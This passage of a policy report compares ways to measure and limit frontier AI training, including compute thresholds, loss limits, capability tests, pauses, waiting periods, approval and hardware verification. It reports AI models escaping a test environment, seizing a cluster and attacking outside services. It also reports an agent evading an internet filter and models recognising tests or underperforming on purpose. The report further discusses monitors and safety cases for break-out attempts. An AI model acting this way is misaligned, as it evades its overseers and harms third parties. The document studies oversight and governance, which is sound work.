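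Frontier runs grow over the same period, so the threshold also covers a growing number of models that are well behind the frontier. Legislators have to raise it as the leading developers' runs grow if they want to cover only those developers, and lower it if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the state's definition.

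### Compute added after the first run

Models also gain capability after pretraining, so a law has to specify whether later training counts. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the EU guidelines treat all further training by the original developer as part of the same model. An outside company that modifies the model becomes its "provider", with the legal duties that carries, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

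According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, an outside company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The company's duties normally cover only its own changes. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a provider that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models. California has no separate fraction for outside companies, and its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

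The one-third rule spares most small companies, as intended, but training that falls below the threshold can still add a lot of capability. The reinforcement learning that more than quadrupled DeepSeek's score on a mathematics contest took only about 4% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. An outside company could do eight times that much training on someone else's model and still not count as a provider.

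Regulators could also measure all the compute a company uses for research, including the small experiments that lead to better algorithms. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by a year.

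This avoids some of the trouble with efficiency, because slower research also slows efficiency gains. But deciding which research counts as capability research requires judgement. A method that makes a model's reasoning easier to check may also make the model more useful, and Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also seem fairly easy to game.

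### A limit based on loss

In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI itself wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and to make passing the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the model.

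Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't set a limit there himself. At that loss, a model typically assigns about 50% probability to the correct next token, compared with 47% at 0.76, the level at which OpenAI made its mathematical breakthroughs. At the 2026 pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to this range in five to six months, which would leave developers little time to agree on a limit. At the slower pace before 2026, it would take about three years.

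A limit on loss has a big advantage over a limit on compute, because a loss limit of 0.7 doesn't get weaker when developers find ways to reach 0.7 with fewer chips. Developers can't know the loss exactly before a run, but they can forecast it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers can also measure the loss during a run and stop when it nears the limit.

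Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that developers test their models on different data and use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit. For example, OpenAI's tokenizer might split a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and a competitor's might split it into 320. If both models predict the file equally well, with a total loss of 200, OpenAI's loss per token is 0.80 and the competitor's is about 0.63, which would put the competitor alone past any limit set between the two.

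Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes solves this, because both models then score 0.2. Suleyman suggests reporting the result in bits per byte, which would be 0.29 here. Mowshowitz reports that Suleyman also published a loss of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman places "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' losses are directly comparable because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's data and uses its tokenizer, but Suleyman calls that access a special case.

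Other companies would need a common test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The third party would have to keep it secret, since a company that knew the text in it could train its model to predict that text badly and everything else well.

Pachocki also admits that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the MMLU exam followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the loss they estimated for each model. So loss may predict general performance quite well, but it doesn't predict which new ability will appear at a loss of 0.7. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance what would appear at the earlier levels.

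The most serious weakness he concedes is that loss doesn't measure progress made outside pretraining, such as the large gain from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter models despite the limit.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the avoidable loss, meaning the part above this floor, shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.155. If the floor is 0.3, cutting the loss from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss and takes about 4 times the compute. If the floor is 0.6, the same cut removes half of it and takes about 90 times the compute. These figures are only illustrative because the exponent comes from other text. Still,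 the same gap between two loss limits could represent very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor.

### Gaming the loss, and progress that builds up

Under a limit on loss, companies would want their models to look worse at prediction than they are. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. A company could also mix noise into its model's predictions and remove it later. Moving 10% of the probability to random tokens raises the loss by about 0.1, from 0.65 to 0.75, for example.

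Auditors with access to the code would probably catch both tricks. They would have more trouble if a company changed its tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since there could be good technical reasons for either. Davidmanheim thinks base-model perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

A limit on loss, like a cap on compute, creates an overhang because companies find better pretraining methods that they can't yet use in full. A rival could also steal these methods. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, but research is difficult to restrict. Even without limits on research, they think the proposal would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply.

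Pachocki's essay doesn't specify who that would be. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that the proposal also doesn't define the milestone or specify how to measure it.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people worry about. A capability threshold describes an ability that would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers can't safely test this on real systems such as power stations, so they build simulated targets, decide what score would suggest the ability, and see whether the model reaches that score.

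Each test is useful only for a while. If a model's underlying ability rises in equal steps, its scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A score of 5% looks reassuring even though the model is only three steps from 50%. Above 95%, the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a much better one, and researchers call it saturated. Pachocki notes that benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated around the time of GPT-4. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show that a newer model is safely below one. The developer then has to build a harder test or assume that the model has the ability.

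Abilities can also appear suddenly when a task has many steps. If an attack takes 50 steps that must all succeed, increasing the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from 8% to 61%. One model could therefore look harmless and its successor dangerous, even though the successor is only slightly more reliable at each step.

The biggest problem for a limit on training is that nobody can test a model before it exists. If the model fails the test, the company already has a dangerous model that someone could steal or misuse. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, or leave a margin by stopping at 20% if they think the danger begins at 50%. The margin has to allow for later improvements in how people use the model. For example, different software changed GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark by 37 points.

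Results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better than usual or do badly on purpose. A low score is then weak evidence of what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. Testers can reduce the problem by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but this takes time and requires deeper access to the model than most outsiders have.

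### The amount and type of data

No major regime uses the amount of training data as its main trigger. Training compute already depends on the amount of data, and ranking models by data alone can put them in the wrong order. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 20 trillion tokens would cover the small model, which is probably far too weak to be dangerous, but not the large one.

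Developers can also use filtering, repetition and generated data to reduce the count without making the model worse. The AI Act mentions the dataset's size and quality only as one of several factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

The type of data works better as a trigger for rules about narrow dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Combining data type with compute makes sense because a biological model can be dangerous while using far less compute than a frontier language model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

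Disclosing data would mainly help regulators check the other measures. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission issued a template for these in July 2025. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office more detailed documentation if it asks. Suppose a company reports using 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator can ask about the difference. With access to the dataset, inspectors could also look for test questions, which inflate capability scores, or for text that the company added to make its loss look worse.

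### Using several measures together

| Measure | Known before training? | Comparable across developers? | Follows capability? | Can outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes as a count, but some developers use it more efficiently | Loosely, and a fixed threshold gets out of date | Fairly well, with records of chip use |
| Loss | Roughly, from smaller runs | With a common test set and scores per byte | Well in pretraining, poorly in post-training | With access to the base model |
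| Capability tests | No | If everyone uses the same set-up | Best, until models saturate or recognise the test | With access to the finished model |
| Amount of data | Mostly | Poorly | Poorly | With access to the dataset, though a company can hide copies |

Most people proposing these measures would combine them. Leicht wants to use limits on inputs, safety requirements and limits on the speed of progress in sequence. Larsen and colleagues see a perplexity limit as one part of a larger regime. The measurements also become available at different times. A regulator could use planned compute to decide which runs to examine, track loss during those runs, and test capabilities before the company uses the model or trains it further.

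A company with unusually efficient methods might plan a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss this run, but a regulator could tell from the loss that the base model was unusually good. If the company then added months of reinforcement learning, the loss would be a poor guide to the final model's capabilities, and the regulator would need capability tests to see how much the model had improved. The regulator would have to require these measurements below 10^25 FLOP too, or nobody would take them.

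A rule that acts when any one of several measures crosses its threshold flags more dangerous runs than a single measure would, but also more harmless ones. If three measures each independently missed 20% of dangerous runs, the combined rule would miss less than 1%. If each also independently flagged 10% of harmless runs, the combined rule would flag 27% of them. Real measures aren't independent, because a completely hidden run would escape all three.

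The AI Act combines compute and capability in a simpler way. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This keeps the burden on most developers low, but the Commission has to notice highly capable models below the threshold without their developers having to report their compute.

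## Pauses, waiting periods and approvals for training

A threshold slows training only if reaching it requires the developer to do something. These requirements, or gates, differ in what triggers them, which work stops and which continues, who decides, and what lets training start again. OpenAI and Anthropic both put gates on their own training in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how gates work in practice.

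### Three company pauses

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An attack by its own models, and signs that the next one had dangerous hacking abilities | Agents getting past limits on their internet access | A higher internal standard for safety and security |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
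| What continued | Smaller runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models | Smaller-scale research and releases |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What reopens it | Safer research environments, more monitoring, and evidence of alignment | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Enough progress on safety and security by January |

An attack in July led to the August pause. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, write that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also temporarily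 stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code better and to widen its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every token while the model uses tools, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. It also reported significant costs and delays to frontier research, but gave no figure. The delays can't have been very long, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

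The September pause was wider, but its exact scope is unclear. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, since it doesn't need tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI later wrote in its statement on limits that it had paused training and evaluation "at a real competitive cost". The statement uses the past tense but doesn't say whether or when all the work resumed.

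Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or reasonable concern about one had caused it (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). The company pushed pretraining back by at least six weeks and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. In the meantime, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

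Reassigning these people may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. For six weeks, Anthropic can use the chips meant for pretraining for other work, such as reinforcement learning or serving customers, but an engineer who spends the winter securing model weights isn't improving the next training recipe.

Rivals kept developing models during OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the month it had planned to start pretraining their successor. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop.

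Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic risks, but a six-week delay does little to slow the whole field. A company that stopped all progress for six weeks every year would still make about 88% of its usual progress, and Anthropic stopped much less than that.

### When a model helps build its successor

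Suppose a company finishes a model in July. Its researchers use it for ordinary jobs such as writing code for experiments, filtering data and looking for bugs that waste chip time. With its help, they finish their experiments sooner, find a better training recipe, and complete the next model in October instead of December. The October model is better at the same jobs, so its successor may take even less time to develop.

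Companies have used mild forms of this loop for years. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. Fist and Khan point out that the loop might not speed up much, because companies could run short of chips for experiments or each improvement could take more work than the last.

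The best outside evidence on the strength of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including training compute figures and scores of unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

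Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report as finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

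Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, and the pace is now 2, where 1 is the pace without the acceleration, barring everyone at Anthropic from using AI for research would reduce it to about 1.2, a slowdown of 40%. The slowdown would be 18% if the true pace is 1.3, and 53% if it is 3. So even a complete ban on AI help in research, as things stood in October 2026, might have slowed Anthropic by between a fifth and a half.

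Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait three days for an experiment to finish.

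The estimate of 2 also has problems. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving unusually fast on these tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, though the secrecy also protects its business.

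### What a waiting period would delay

A waiting period temporarily keeps a new model out of research that would improve its successors. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. During that time, Anthropic can still test the model, use it for safety research, or sell it. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

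The simplest way to estimate the delay is to multiply the waiting period by the number of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that after self-improvement takes off, six generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. If nothing improved during the waiting periods, the 14-day rule would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for Amodei's legal version.

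Both results are too high, because research goes on during the wait with the help of the previous model. What the company loses is the difference in speed between the old model and the new one:

delay = waiting period × (1 − speed with the old model / speed with the new model)

If the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it 2 times as fast, waiting sets the company's research back by a fifth of the waiting period. That is about 3 days under Anthropic's rule and 12 to 18 days under the legal version.

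The delay is larger when each model is a big improvement on the last. Suppose each new model would take a company 12 months to build without AI help. The model before A gives no help, A doubles the speed of research, and B, C and D each double it again. The table shows the number of months between models.

| Waiting period | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to E | A to E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
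| None | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| 14 days | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| 60 days | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 90 days | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 16.5 |

Over these four generations, Anthropic's rule delays model E by about four weeks, while the legal version delays it by roughly four to five months. The development speeds are invented, and real development would be harder to shorten to three weeks because training a large model takes time no matter who designed it.

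The last step also shows that a waiting period doesn't guarantee a minimum time between models. With a waiting period of 60 or 90 days, the company builds E in six weeks, before it may use D for research. Once research is fast enough, the company can build the next model with an older one. A regulator would then have to lengthen the period or limit how often new models may appear.

Companies could also reduce the effect by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater", or by using unfinished versions of a model for research before its training officially ends, so a law would have to cover both practices.

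Anthropic presents the 14-day period as a small first step and an experiment, and UNN reports that the company may lengthen it over time. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He also wants to use the time for more thorough safety testing and for keeping people involved in development. Fourteen days is too short for a thorough review. METR needed 11 weeks (77 days) to investigate Anthropic, which would fit into a 90-day period but not a 60-day one.

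Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's position is easier to defend if it would lose its lead to a less careful company, but this hardly explains why it could accept 14 days and not, say, 30. On the figures above, doubling the period to 28 days would delay each generation by about three more days at today's modest speed-ups.

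### Approval before training

A pause or waiting period can end because time has passed, whereas an approval requires the developer to persuade someone before proceeding. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

The natural form for such a demonstration is a safety case, which OpenAI already writes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs. In a simplified example, a company plans a run in which the model will make a million attempts at tasks, and claims that the model is very unlikely to break out of the training environment. As evidence, staff plant 200 fake break-out attempts in the records of earlier training, and the monitoring software catches 196 of them, or 98%. From tests on the previous model, they estimate that the new one will try to break out about once in 100,000 task attempts,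 or about ten times during the run. The chance that at least one of the ten gets past the monitor is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

That is clearly too high, so the company adds a second barrier that stops 95% of the attempts the monitor misses. The risk falls to about 1%, and a reviewer then has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The reviewer should also doubt the numbers. Fake attempts written by people may be easier to spot than a model's own, and both barriers might fail for the same reason. The rate of one in 100,000 comes from an older model, and the run is meant to produce a more capable one. A safety case could deal with the last problem by covering only a limited range of capability. The company would test unfinished versions during the run and stop if one exceeded that range.

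OpenAI also wants "evolving limits" on how much smarter AI may become than people. It thinks people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. A company could therefore exceed the limit even with an excellent safety case. The limit could rise as people became more capable or safety techniques improved. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should go, but does not name a body to set or enforce the limit.

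Amodei is more specific about who decides. His outline for American legislation has five principles:

- Risk assessment: companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
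- Embedded evaluators: independent experts work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Limits on self-improvement: the waiting period applies to each much more capable model.
- Pacing: regulators can block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary promises because even one company that breaks them can put the public at risk. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the new law.

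Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that risk reports and tests will have any force. He says companies could easily write reports that satisfy the law without being candid, and complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another as its real policy.

Anthropic's own reporting gives some grounds for this worry. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the public version of the August 2026 report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least one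 newer model. An approval system with the same delay would be reviewing models that the company had already replaced, unless training had to wait for approval.

### Objections to a regulator's veto

Giving a regulator the power to refuse training runs creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This is a real concern because the two most detailed proposals come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could favour criteria that suit their own methods or requirements that only rich companies can afford. If a safety case costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. Requiring approval only above a high threshold would spare most small developers, but not one trying to catch up with the frontier.

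The greater danger may be that reviewers are too lenient. Few people can judge a frontier safety case, and many of them work for AI companies or may want to later. Outside reviewers also depend on the companies for information. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also decided what METR could publish. OpenAI concedes that applying any standard will take "some degree of judgment", and companies can lobby to influence that judgment.

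Slower training also delays useful products. Fist and Khan say that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly", because AI could lead to new cures and cheap robotic labour. They would prepare the tools for a slowdown now and use them only if automated research turns out to be as dangerous as many developers fear. A waiting period would delay useful products less than refusing a training run, which would leave no new model to use. During a waiting period, drug companies could use a new model from the day of its release while its developer waited to use it on AI research.

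President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. Amodei would slow China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against distillation. American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Mathur. In the table above, a 90-day waiting period led to a delay of 5.25 months over four generations. If Chinese companies had no such rule, this delay would use up nearly all of a six-month lead or less than half of a 12-month one, so the outcome depends a lot on whether the export controls work.

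Other critics think approvals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, says the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anyone who thinks no safety case for superintelligence could be good enough would see any process that could approve it as a mistake.

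### Approved retraining of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including software that uses AI, already approves some retraining in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes such a device normally has to apply again, which is slow for software that could improve every few months. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes along with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA set out how this works for AI in its final guidance of December 2024.

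The plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining procedure, the tests a new version must pass, and how the update will reach users. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

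Take an imaginary program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The manufacturer tests it on 1,000 scans that it keeps out of training, 400 with bleeding and 600 without. The program finds 360 of the 400 cases and raises 72 false alarms. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the program every three months on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 360 cases and raises no more than 72 false alarms. (A real plan would also allow for chance, and for the risk of tuning the program to one set of test scans.)

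In March, the retrained program finds 372 cases and raises 66 false alarms, so the manufacturer releases it. In June, the next version finds 380 cases but raises 96 false alarms, so it fails and hospitals keep the March version. In September, the manufacturer wants to train the program to find tumours as well. The plan doesn't cover this, so the manufacturer has to ask the FDA.

A regulator of frontier AI could use the same method to avoid reviewing every small fine-tune. It might approve a year of routine updates in advance, as long as each used less than a set amount of compute and left the model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities roughly unchanged. A new pretraining run or a large reinforcement learning programme would need its own approval.

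The comparison doesn't hold for those larger runs, though. The FDA knows what the brain-scan program is for and can list nearly everything it should be able to do. A frontier developer trains a model partly to find out what it can do, and the most worrying abilities may be ones nobody thought to include in the plan. A frontier model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which the brain-scan program won't do on its 1,000 test scans.

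The FDA's approval also comes later, because it controls what manufacturers sell. A bad version can't hurt patients while it is still in the laboratory, and the manufacturer can usually restore the old version if an update goes wrong. Frontier models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, and a developer can't take back a stolen model. Approval for frontier models would therefore have to come before the training run, when the regulator has much less to test.

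## Checking that a training limit is kept

A regulator that approves training runs also has to find out about runs that were never submitted for approval. Current rules mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that none of them provides an independent technical way to check those figures.

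The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that outsiders might want to confirm, including the properties of a training run and the size of a developer's computing resources. To check that a training limit is kept, an inspector has to find out whether a run took place, how large it was, and whether a cluster of chips is training a model or only serving one to users.

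### Telling training from serving

A training run can't use more operations than the chips can perform, so the number of chips at a site limits what anyone could have trained there. Suppose each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need more than six years.

The inspector also needs to know whether the chips are training a model or serving one. When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly combine the parameter updates each has computed. This causes heavy traffic across the whole cluster, and power use stays high for weeks. To serve a model, an operator runs many separate copies on a few chips each, and the load varies with demand.

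Ansari reports that software using signals like these has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, most of the clusters it flags could be innocent. If 10 of 1,000 clusters are training illegally and the software misjudges 5% of both violators and innocent clusters, it flags nine or ten violators and about 50 innocent clusters.

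A complete stop to training is simpler to check than a cap, because under a cap inspectors have to measure the training runs they find as well as detect them. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, so that any sign of training would be a violation.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to see than pretraining

Large pretraining runs are the easiest to detect. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. The fine-tuning that restored the missing biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took only two chips and 17 hours. No realistic inspection system would find a run that small. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy may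 have a breakdown point, a size below which runs can't be caught.

Reinforcement learning falls in between because much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which is inference. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. But chips generate text inefficiently because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains. If chips ran at 5% of their maximum speed while generating and 40% while learning, generation would take up about 73% of the chip time. For most of the run, power use could therefore look like that of a busy chatbot.

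The parameters of a model used in a product usually stay the same for weeks, while those of a model in reinforcement learning change after every round. An inspector could therefore detect this training by checking whether a cluster is running the same approved model as the day before, though the methods for doing so still need work.

The kind of waiting period Amodei wants is even harder to check, because it would forbid using ordinary inference for a particular purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was using a model for restricted research.

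### Which tools are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. These five would do much of the monitoring:

| Tool | What it can show | What it misses | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Developers' own data centres | Ready |
| Software that recognises training | Whether a cluster is training | Possibly, operators who disguise their work | Ready where operators cooperate |
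| Power monitoring | That a large cluster exists and is busy | Whether it is training AI or modelling the climate | Ready for rough detection |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Customers who split orders between companies | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has done | Most chips already sold | Needs research |

All these methods work better with a chip registry, which records each chip from the factory to its current owner. Fithian thinks governments could find most existing chips because they leave long paper trails. For example, a business that buys $10 million of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. Smuggled chips leave much less of a trail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites evidence that large numbers of chips have reached countries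 under American export controls. It also mentions buyers who trained AI on many connected gaming chips, which a registry of data-centre chips would not cover.

A chip could help by proving its location. In one approach, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server.

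A more ambitious approach is to build meters into the chips. One design scatters about 10,000 small locks across a chip. Each lock has an allowance that the chip uses up as it works, and the chip then needs a new licence. On Nvidia's H100, the locks would take up less than 1% of the area. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything going in and out. The cheapest option is to adapt counters the H100 already has, but Nvidia built those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat.

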